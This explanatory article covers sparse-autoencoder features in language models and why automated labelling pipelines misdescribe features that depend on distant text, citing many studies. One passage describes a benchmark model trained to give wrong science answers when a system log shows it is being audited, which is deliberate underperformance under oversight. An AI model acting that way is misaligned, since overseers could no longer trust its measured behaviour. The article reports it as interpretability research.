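# Language-model features that need long context to interpret

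## Features, sparse autoencoders and automated explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal activity. In language models, researchers break that activity into many components, called features, and give each one a short description such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". One model can yield millions of features, too many for people to label, so a second language model usually writes the descriptions from short excerpts of text on which each feature is active. This works well when the excerpt contains whatever activated the feature. But sometimes the cause lies hundreds of words earlier, or the feature represents something about a whole passage, and the second model instead describes whatever happened to be nearby.

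### How earlier text reaches a token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector for one token at one point in the network.

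Transformers alternate two kinds of layer. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, treats each token's vector on its own. The attention layer moves information between tokens, and consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ of every token up to and including $i$ by a matrix, which gives a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$.
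2. It takes a weighted sum of these, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ come from comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at $j$, and they sum to one.
3. It multiplies $r_i$ by a second matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$.

This sum doesn't inherently favour nearby tokens. Models do encode position, and some heads attend mostly to the last token or two, but a token 500 positions back can count for more than the adjacent one if its contents match well. Elhage and colleagues found a clear example, which they call an induction head, in models with at least two attention layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, identifies the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next.

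The activation at one token depends on that token and all the text before it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites two earlier findings that illustrate this. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activation at a full stop carries summary information about the sentence it closes, and Geva and colleagues found that a model concentrates its information about a person or place at the last token of the name. A reader who saw only the full stop could not guess what information its activation carried.

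### Sparse autoencoders

Most individual neurons in a language model are hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more things than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is one such direction, active on only a small share of tokens.

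A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding these directions. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, and it learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active hidden units. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature activations,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the features, each in proportion to its activation:

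$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, averaged over many activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to leave most features at zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that this second penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. Some later designs drop it and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

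Bricken and colleagues' main autoencoder split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest autoencoder. The autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, and no feature represents the rest.

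The standard SAE, or token-level SAE, encodes each token's activation separately, without using the features that were active on the previous token. Training also discards the order of the text. Bricken and colleagues took activations from 250 tokens in each of 40 million stretches of text and shuffled them, so that each batch mixed unrelated documents. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes this as an assumption that the underlying concepts are independent over time. Some newer designs drop the assumption, either by giving a whole span of text one code, as in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), or by pushing some features towards similar values on adjacent tokens, as in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

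The features of a token-level SAE can depend on more than a single token. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) observe in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder handles tokens one at a time, but the activations it receives already integrate the preceding context. Attention adds this context before the activations reach the autoencoder. A feature can therefore fire on the word "it" because of a paragraph two pages earlier. The encoder can detect such a feature without difficulty, but it is harder to explain why the feature fired.

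### Writing and scoring a description

An explanation pipeline automates this job. The approach goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which applied it to neurons because SAEs for language models were not yet widely used. The pipeline collects text on which the unit fires, shows excerpts to a language model (the explainer) that describes the pattern, and scores the description by having a language model (the scorer) use it to predict where the unit fires.

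*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), summarises the original method for generating automated explanations. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then received the tokens of these texts with their activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later built its own pipeline, the input listed one token and its activation per line. To test the explanation, GPT-4 used it alone to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score depended on how well these predictions correlated with the real activations.

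In its announcement under the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations for the model's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and could fail badly on texts unlike those in the sample.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features, with Claude 2 as both explainer and scorer, and found that it predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons. They also changed the sample to cover the whole range of activation strengths, because the top examples alone can make a unit look more coherent than it is.

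Many people now run or copy the open-source pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built at EleutherAI and described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). The pipeline collects activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024) receives 40 excerpts of only 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between delimiters and their strengths listed after the text. At these settings, a million descriptions cost about $200. Excerpts with the strongest activations give concise descriptions that miss the weaker activations, whereas excerpts from across the whole range can give descriptions too broad to be much use.

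Three scores recur in this literature.

- **Simulation** is Bills and colleagues' measure. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token of an excerpt, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.
- **Detection** asks a coarser question. The scorer reads whole excerpts, some with the feature active and some without, and says which of them activate it. It need not find the token.
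- **Fuzzing** puts marks around certain tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer says whether the marks are in the right places, that is, on tokens where the feature fires.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing largely to save money. With Llama 70B as scorer, they estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation and $18,700 for the token-by-token form. The cheaper scores agree reasonably well with human ratings. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It is worth running both fuzzing and detection because they measure different things. A description that names the right tokens but gives no useful information about their context can do well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection, especially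 if the tokens are common.

Average automated scores can also be misleading. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Its features had a higher median automated score than features from the original model. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which made them trivial to describe and predict. Automated scores favor features that can be explained by the token they fire on alone.

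Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis, which seems right. A label based only on selected activating examples is weak evidence. It becomes moderate evidence if it predicts where the feature fires and where it does not on unseen text, and stronger evidence if it also holds up against counterexamples and near misses chosen to expose its errors.

### What "long context" can mean

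Paulo and colleagues knew that 32 tokens would not be enough for every feature. They expected poor results for "features active over longer contexts" and left what they called long-range features for future work. "Long-range" could mean that the evidence lies far back, that the feature stays active over many tokens, or that it represents something about a whole passage. The ambiguity matters in practice because a feature can have any one of these properties without the others.

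The excerpt window is the number of tokens around an activation that the explainer or scorer is given. A long-range feature is one whose activation depends on text further back than that, in practice more than a few dozen tokens. For example, a feature might fire on a surname only if the text has already introduced the person. If a news story introduces Dr Amina Okafor at token 120 and includes "Okafor declined to comment" at token 620, the feature fires only on the surname at token 620. A 32-token excerpt around that token would include the surname, a verb and some of the next sentence, but not the introduction. The explainer would probably produce a label like "surnames in news reports", which fits every example it was given but is wrong because the feature fires only on surnames of people already introduced.

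Persistence is how long a feature, or the signal along its direction, stays raised after it first fires. Luo and colleagues measure the signal. They project the activation at each token onto the feature's direction, which gives a number $p_j^{(t)}$ for feature $j$ at token $t$, and compute

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]} .$$

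$R_j$ is 1 if the rise along the feature's direction fully remains $\tau$ tokens after the feature fired, and 0 if the projection has returned to its average. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, two small open models, $R_j$ fell more slowly in real documents than in control text made of sentences from different documents. So some of the persistence comes from the document's continuity across sentences. Persistence also varied a great deal from feature to feature.

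None of this measures how much text a reader needs to recognise the feature. A feature for organic chemistry might stay active through 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article, but almost any 32 of them would be enough to recognise it because they would mention a reagent or a reaction. Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature is a real example. It can be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, and it is the only feature active by the end of a long one, but a short run of A, T, C and G is enough to identify it.

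A passage-level property belongs to a span of text as a whole, such as its topic, tone or correctness, and need not show at any single token. The span can be short. Der and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's one-sentence answer that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). The sentence contains everything needed to see the mistake. A token-level SAE found features in it including digit sums and numerical reasoning, but none for the error. An SAE they had trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation produced a feature described as incorrect answers to digit-exclusion puzzles. They picked this case by hand, for its contrast, from 316,000 held-out turns, so it shows that such a gap can occur but is little evidence of how often. They also remark that conceptual features in token-level SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions across a text.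 A feature can therefore concern the whole passage and still have poor persistence.

The properties can coincide. If a user asks at the start of a long chat for every answer to rhyme, a feature for "replying in verse, as requested" could depend on distant text, stay active for pages and describe the reply as a whole. But the properties need different remedies. A longer excerpt would make it possible to explain the Okafor feature, but would add little for organic chemistry and would not have helped with the wrong answer about 95, where the whole sentence was already in view. Searching for long-range features by ranking them on persistence will miss the Okafor feature and turn up many topic features that 32 tokens are enough to explain.

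## Which features depend on distant text

Earlier text reaches a token through attention, so the outputs of attention layers are a sensible place to look for features that depend on that text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the weighted sums from all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained an SAE to rebuild it. They did this for one layer of GELU-2L (a two-layer research model), one layer of Google's Gemma-2B, and all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 100 million parameters.

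Joining the heads end to end makes it easy to see which head a feature comes from. The feature's direction $d_i$ splits into one piece $d_{i,k}$ per head, and the share

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

estimates how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$. Because a head's output is a sum over tokens, Kissane and colleagues could also divide each activation among the earlier tokens that supplied it, which shows where the evidence lies.

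The SAEs were trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so no activation they learned from had more than 127 tokens before it. "Long-range" in this work therefore means tens of tokens, and these SAEs provide no evidence about features that need a whole chapter of context.

### Repeated text

Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, which come from induction heads, and studied one from GELU-2L in detail. It fires when a token appears for the second time, if "board" followed that token the first time. If a page mentions a blackboard and later contains "black", the feature fires on the second "black" and raises the probability of "board". The feature depends on the earlier "blackboard", which can be any distance back.

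To test this description, they first checked whether the feature fires only on the pattern, by comparing its activations with a simple rule they wrote to detect the pattern. Strong activations matched the rule closely. Weak ones included many false positives, though some of these were inexact repeats that the rule was too crude to catch. They then checked whether the feature always fires on the pattern. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and found that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the text gave stronger grounds for repeating some other word. These misses therefore reflect flaws in the rule more than in the description.

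The attribution results are consistent with this. One induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. Earlier "board" tokens account for most of the variance across all activations, and more than 99.9% when weak activations are excluded.

Kissane and colleagues then tested two rival descriptions of the feature. The first was that it responds to any repeated pair of tokens. When they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice over, the feature fired only where "board" was due to recur. The second was that it fires whenever the model expects "board". The feature did not fire on a sentence about a student who runs her fingernails down a chalk-, where "board" is the obvious continuation, but it did fire when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the same sentence. The second test is especially relevant to judging descriptions, because a reader who saw only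 the text around each activation would describe the feature as "words that come before 'board'".

To estimate how many features behave like this, Kissane and colleagues selected all 586 features in the GELU-2L autoencoder that got at least 60% of their direction from the same induction head. For each feature, they sampled 200 examples containing the token it promotes most. A feature passed if, more than 60% of the time, it was inactive before the first occurrence of the pair and active before later ones. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features that got little of their direction from that head. They estimate that this family makes up about 5% of the autoencoder's live features (those that fire at all often), but call the method crude and likely to make errors in both directions. A pipeline that gets the "board" feature wrong would probably get most of the others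 wrong in the same way.

Some induction features need more than one matching token. In GPT-2 Small, two heads in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5, both perform induction and had seemed redundant. But the features attributed mostly to head 5.1 need the text to repeat "A B" before they predict the "C" that followed it earlier. Kissane and colleagues confirmed the difference without SAEs. On random repeated tokens, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1 scored under 0.3 when one token matched and over 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token. They then took real examples with longer matches and replaced one token so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

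Induction features can be long-prefix or short-prefix. The length is that of the matching text, some of which is right beside the current token, not the distance back to the first occurrence. A good description of a long-prefix feature has to mention both the local match and the distant one.

### Names and sequences

GPT-2 Small also has families of features that depend on earlier text and were not found in GELU-2L. Duplicate-token features fire on a repeated token and depend on its previous occurrence. Successor features fire in numbered lists, dates and similar sequences, and depend on the previous item to promote the next. Suppression features make the model less likely to repeat an earlier token. In the later layers, many features each promote one particular name and depend on that name's earlier occurrences.

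Kissane and colleagues looked most closely at names in a well-known test sentence, in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model uses some signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues switched off the layer 5 features one at a time at the second "John" and found three that noticeably weakened the model's preference for "Mary". All three fire on repeated tokens and depend on whether the earlier occurrence came just before or just after "and".

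To test this, they altered the prompts and put the resulting attention outputs into the original run. When they changed all the names and added filler both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right answer. When they only changed "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. Other replacements gave figures from 29% to 68%. These features thus depend partly on a small connecting word next to the first mention, and moving that mention further away made little difference.

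This is the closest case here to tracking a person through a text, but the features respond to a name that occurs twice, and tracking a person takes more than that. The hypothetical Okafor feature would have to fire on a surname only if the text has introduced its owner, and another feature might have to connect "the doctor" in one paragraph with a name in another. The John and Mary experiments don't test either. They do show that the words around a first mention can matter as much as the mention itself, so an explainer given only a list of earlier names would still lack the evidence it needs.

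### Tasks set by examples

A prompt can set a task by example, as in "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". To continue with "slow", the model has to infer the task from the earlier pairs. Averaging the model's activations at the arrows over many such prompts produces a task vector. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the task.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, asked which SAE features make up these vectors in Gemma 1 2B, across 23 tasks such as antonyms, translation and capital cities. Passing a task vector straight through the SAE worked badly. It produced more than ten active features on average, mostly irrelevant, partly because an average over many activations is unlike anything the SAE met in training. So they adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ directly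 to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the right answers on prompts without examples when the rebuilt vector is added. The second pushes unneeded weights to zero. This removed about 70% of the active features and kept most of the effect.

The remaining features included "task-execution features." On prompts with examples, 89.8% of their activation falls on the arrows, just before the model must answer. Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples usually improved performance on a single task, with some overlap among related tasks such as translation. One layer earlier are "task-detection features," which fire on the answers in completed examples (96.8% of their activation) and never on the arrows.

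Detection and execution features are causally connected. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the direction of each task's main detection feature and held the attention patterns fixed, the activation of the execution features fell substantially for most tasks. The connection was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For the other tasks, this is good evidence that an execution feature fires on the last arrow because of the content of earlier examples.

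In a prompt that lists opposites, "Hot → cold" and a line break come to about four tokens, so the nearest evidence is only a few tokens back. An explainer in this case lacks the right kind of text. On ordinary web pages, the antonym execution feature fires on the "and" of "hot and cold", and a translation feature fires just before the English version of a foreign phrase, such as a bracketed gloss of "joie de vivre". Someone who saw only those examples would describe the antonym feature as "conjunctions between opposites", which is accurate but omits that the feature also fires on the arrow in a prompt full of opposites.

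Kharlapenko and colleagues also suspect that execution features may be even less related to their top examples in tasks where the prompt gives familiar objects new relationships. Other researchers have found that models rearrange their representations of the objects in response to such prompts.

### Lines of fixed width

Old emails, court rulings and program code often have a line break about every 80 characters. To predict the next break, a model has to track how far along the line it is, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that draws on several layers at once, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line,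 the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

They found several connected groups of features.

- Ten features encode the number of characters since the last line break. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count rises.
- Features on the newline token itself encode the width of the line that has just ended.
- Boundary features fire as the current line approaches that width. They depend on attention heads that attend from the current token to the last newline when the count is slightly below the width.
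- Some later features fire only if the next word would overrun the line, and they make a line break more likely.

The character count starts with a rough estimate from several heads in the first layer. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline, and its output corresponds to about $s\mu$ characters, where $\mu$ is the average token length of roughly 4. After that, its attention spreads over recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r$. Once none of its attention falls on the newline, its output corresponds to $(s + r)\mu$. A correction allows for tokens longer or shorter than average. The heads have different values of $s$ and $r$, and the sum of their outputs is fairly precise. Five heads in the first layer give an $R^2$ of 0.93 for the true count, and 11 heads across two layers give 0.97.

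Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses its count of the characters in the current line. They took a prompt that stopped 42 characters into a line and overwrote the part of the activations that encodes the count, so that it encoded a different position. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Erasing the same part hurt the model's predictions badly only where a line break came next.

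The character-count features depend on text back to the last newline, which is at most about 37 tokens away in a 150-character line. The line-width features need at least one finished line, and possibly many more. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the longest line so far or a running average of recent ones. How much context the width features need is therefore still unknown, and the obvious local description ("the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long") may be incomplete.

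Some open models have counting features like Claude's. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a self-published replication from the company T-Tech, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) tested several open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. They searched public SAEs for the features whose average activation varies most with position in the line. Both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B have features that peak in the middle of the line, one at about character 62 and another at about 69. In each model, the peaks of the 20 most position-dependent features are spread over nearly the whole line.

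Someone who studied only GPT-2 would underestimate this family of features. GPT-2 predicted the line breaks correctly only 12 to 20% of the time, even in its largest version, while Gemma 2 reached 71 to 78%. Pythia-410M, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 64%, so size doesn't explain the gap. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data. GPT-2's SAEs also contain position-sensitive features, but they are less distinct.

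Sinii and Balagansky also read the automatic descriptions of these features and found that they often miss the connection with position. This is their judgement, and they give no error rate, but it is the most direct evidence among these cases that automatic labels go wrong on such features. Distance only partly explains the errors. A feature that peaks at character 62 is only about 15 tokens past the newline, so even a short excerpt could include the line break. The explainer would still have to infer that the feature depends on character count from examples that have no words in common.

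The width features raise a further difficulty, because more text would help to describe what they respond to but not what they are for. Their main use is to let later tokens find the right newline. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out more generally that a feature can influence where the next layer's attention goes without corresponding to any recognisable word. They estimate this influence from the weights, by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrices that a head uses to compare tokens. One product shows how the feature changes what a token attends to, and the other shows how it changes the attention that the token receives from later ones. A list of the feature's top excerpts shows neither effect.

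### Topic, language and behaviour

Other features depend on context more loosely and fire over a stretch of text. Kissane and colleagues divide them into local-context and high-level-context features by whether the stretch has a clear end.

Their example of a local feature fires in questions that begin with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. To test this description, they marked the first ten tokens after each "Which", stopping early at punctuation, and strong activations matched the marked tokens well. The word "Which" accounts for more than half of the variance in the activations, and for over 95% among the stronger ones. At least three attention heads contribute, so the feature would be hard to find by studying heads one at a time. The feature depends on earlier text, but that text is close by, so it isn't long-range under any useful definition.

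Their high-level example fires in text about pets, often for almost the whole passage. Most of its activation comes from one attention head, which collects information from earlier words like "dog" and "veterinary". A hand-made list of such words accounts for most of the variance in the feature's activation, and for over 90% among strong activations. The first such word may be far back, but there is usually a more recent one too, and the attribution doesn't show that the feature depends on the distant words when nearer ones are available. Testing that would require removing the distant words.

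Features for a document's language or type also depend on distant text. Work on such features predates SAEs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study led by Wes Gurnee, described individual neurons that respond to the language or type of a text. Among SAE features, Kissane and colleagues found simple ones for contexts such as news articles. They also read the top ten features for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and found signs of long-range context tracking in the first and last layers. One head in the first layer seems to track headlines and numbered lists, and they speculate that one in the last layer adjusts how confident the model's predictions are.

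*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding text that activates a chosen feature, makes a similar distinction. It calls features local if they fire sharply on single tokens, and global if their activation can spread over a paragraph, as with a feature for French. The benchmark uses 205 features from public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama, and grades each for how often it fires, how varied its vocabulary is, and how local it is. These include features for writing styles, topics, programming languages and behaviours such as refusing a request.

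A few words are enough to recognise a feature for French or organic chemistry. A short excerpt may also be enough to recognise a refusal feature, since refusals often have recognisable wording. But if the feature fires because the model judges a request to be harmful, the evidence is in the request, which may be several paragraphs before the reply. The label "refusal" would then describe where the feature fires but not adequately explain why.

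There is less evidence of single features that track traits of a whole conversation. The clearest examples, such as Der and colleagues' feature for wrong answers to digit puzzles, come from autoencoders trained on averages over a turn, so they don't fire on individual tokens. There is still some reason to expect token-level features of this kind. Graham and colleagues' benchmark includes a version of Gemma 2 9B that they trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log in the prompt indicates that someone is auditing it. The model's answers depend on that log, so something in its activations must carry the information forward. But a single SAE feature may not carry it, and the benchmark doesn't test this because it only requires people to find the trigger.

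### What a window of 32 tokens would hide

A 32-token excerpt includes at most 31 tokens before the active token, or about 124 characters at four characters per token. The table sorts the cases by which meaning of "long context" applies. Its last column is an estimate from the distances above, and nobody has measured it feature by feature.

| Feature | Sense of "long context" | What 32 tokens would hide |
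|---|---|---|
| "Board" induction | Distant evidence | The first "blackboard", if it is more than 31 tokens back |
| Repeated name, first seen beside "and" | Distant evidence | The first mention and the word next to it, at the same distance |
| Task execution | Evidence spread over several examples | Little with one-word examples, most of it with paragraph-long ones |
| Characters since the last line break | Moderately distant evidence | The newline, towards the end of lines longer than about 120 characters |
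| Approach to the end of a line | Distant evidence, possibly from the whole document | A complete earlier line, once lines are longer than about 60 characters |
| Question beginning with "Which" | Short persistence | Usually nothing |
| Text about pets | Persistence and a passage-level topic | The topic words, in some excerpts |
| French text | Persistence and a passage-level property | Nothing needed to recognise it |

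Short excerpt windows affect induction and name features most. Even for these features, the window sometimes includes the earlier text they depend on, because people often repeat words within a short span. In one of the "board" feature's own top examples, "blackboard" appears only a few tokens before the second "black". An explainer might receive 40 excerpts, of which ten show both occurrences of "black" and 30 show only the second. The description "words that precede 'board'" fits all 40, while the correct description appears to fit only ten, so a sensible explainer would choose the wrong one.

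Longer excerpts would help most with these two families and with wide lines. They would do little for the antonym feature, because its web examples are already complete. That feature needs examples from a different kind of text. To explain position in a line, the explainer needs the count, perhaps shown as a number beside each token.

### How common they are

None of these studies measured what share of features depend on distant text. The closest figure is from Kissane and colleagues, who found that about 5% of the features in one SAE, trained on the attention outputs of a two-layer model, were induction features. The share could be much higher or lower in an SAE trained on the residual stream of a large model, which has more room for rare features that depend on distant text but also contains many features that the current token explains.

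Other figures are easy to over-interpret. Kissane and colleagues saw a relatively large number of name features among the first 30 random features they read from the later layers of GPT-2 Small, which is a useful hint, but the sample is tiny. Graham and colleagues picked their 205 features to cover every combination of their three gradings, so the proportion of global features in the set reflects how they chose it. Liu and Deng report that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of words. The other three-quarters don't necessarily depend on context, since a feature can fail that test for many reasons. The share also depends on their thresholds, which they calibrated to the median of one layer.

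Estimating how many features depend on distant text would require a random sample of features from a current model, full documents much longer than 128 tokens, and a measurement of how many features stop firing when the earlier text is removed. The documents would also have to include the kinds of text on which these features fire. Ordinary web pages contain few prompts made of worked examples, and a pipeline that strips out line breaks would miss the counting features.

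## Where an explanation pipeline cuts the context

Between training an SAE and publishing a label, researchers cut the text at four points:

1. They train the SAE on sequences of a fixed length.
2. They run the model on sequences of a fixed length, often a different one, to collect the feature's activations.
3. They cut a short excerpt around each activation for the explainer.
4. They cut more excerpts for the scorer.

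Short sequences in training or collection limit the model's own context, so a feature may never form, or may exist but not fire. Short excerpts given to the explainer or scorer don't change the activation, but they leave out the text that caused it.

The Okafor feature, which fires on a surname because the text introduced that person 500 tokens earlier, is a convenient example to follow through all four.

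### Training the autoencoder

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used sequences of 64 tokens for all their experiments, including a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens. Each activation it was trained on had at most 63 tokens before it. Training doesn't reward an SAE for reserving a feature for a pattern that never occurs in its data, so this one could learn the Okafor feature only from stories that repeat a surname soon after introducing its owner. Gao and colleagues list the short context as a limitation, and suspect that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

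Short sequences let a training set draw on more documents for the same number of tokens. The set needs text from many documents because activations from the same document tend to resemble each other. A million tokens make 15,625 sequences of 64 tokens, but only 977 of 1,024 tokens.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) chose the longer option. They trained 256 SAEs, covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and mixed the activations in a buffer to reduce the resemblance. They cut each document off after 1,024 tokens. The Okafor story would fit, but this limit would exclude the closing pages of a long report, where one might expect to find features that depend on its opening.

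It's hard to say how much the training length affects the features. Luo and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on Pythia-160M with sequences of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The autoencoder learns a coefficient for each feature that reflects how much the feature persists from token to token. With 32-token sequences, the median coefficient was 0.122 and the 95th percentile was 0.394. With 512-token sequences, they were 0.151 and 0.502. These changes are small compared with the differences between features, so they used 256 tokens in their main experiments. That's reasonable for a study of persistence, but the Okafor feature need not persist at all, and a stable coefficient doesn't show that an SAE trained on 32 tokens has learned the same long-range features as one trained on 512.

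### Running an SAE past its training length

Running an SAE on longer sequences than it was trained on can fail badly. Joseph Bloom's public SAEs for GPT-2 Small, for example, were trained on sequences of 128 tokens. On web text of 1,024 tokens, they behave normally up to about position 128, after which the number of active features, the reconstruction error and the total activation all rise steeply. The effect is strongest in the early layers, while some later layers behave normally until about position 200. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction also harms GPT-2's predictions much more at these late positions.

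A feature that fires at position 600 in one of these SAEs may therefore fire because the autoencoder has stopped working properly. Such a feature would be easy to mistake for a long-range one, since it fires only after a lot of text.

Part of the cause is probably how GPT-2 encodes position. It adds a separate learned vector for each position to the residual stream, and an SAE trained on 128-token contexts was never trained on the later ones. This plausibly explains most of the error before the first layer, where the activation is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The explanation is less convincing for later layers, where the position vector is a small part of the signal.

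Llama encodes position inside the attention comparison and adds no position vector to the residual stream, so its SAEs should avoid this problem. They could still fail on long text for other reasons.

Reconstruction errors at different lengths also need careful reading, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found. In many models, a few tokens have enormous activations that lie mostly along one direction, the first principal component. SAEs rebuild this direction almost perfectly. If it accounts for a share $w_1$ of the total variance, then

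$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where FVU is the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and "rest" means everything outside that direction. As $w_1$ falls, the total error rises even if the SAE does no worse on the rest. Delisle and Tan's measurements on a public SAE for Pythia-160M show this happening:

| Sequence length | Share of variance in the main direction | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside that direction |
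|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The total error grew fivefold while the error on the rest fell slightly. Someone who plotted only the total would conclude that the SAE breaks down on long text.

This effect can't explain the GPT-2 failure. Nearly all of GPT-2's outlier variance comes from the first token, which the measurements on Bloom's SAEs left out. The number of active features and the model's predictions also deteriorated. Anyone extending an SAE beyond its training length should plot both by position, along with the reconstruction error.

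### Collecting activations

Paulo and colleagues explained features from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 features per layer. The SAE was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, in which three-quarters of the tokens have more than 255 tokens before them. But the team collected its activations in batches of 256 tokens, so no token had more than 255 before it.

Suppose the pipeline splits the Okafor story into consecutive batches. The introduction, at token 120, falls in the first batch and the later surname, at token 620, in the third. When the model processes the third batch, its context doesn't include the introduction, so the feature doesn't fire and the story provides no example. A longer excerpt wouldn't help because there is no activation to put an excerpt around. Stories that introduce a person and repeat the surname within the same batch still provide examples, so the sample over-represents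 cases where the introduction is close to the later surname.

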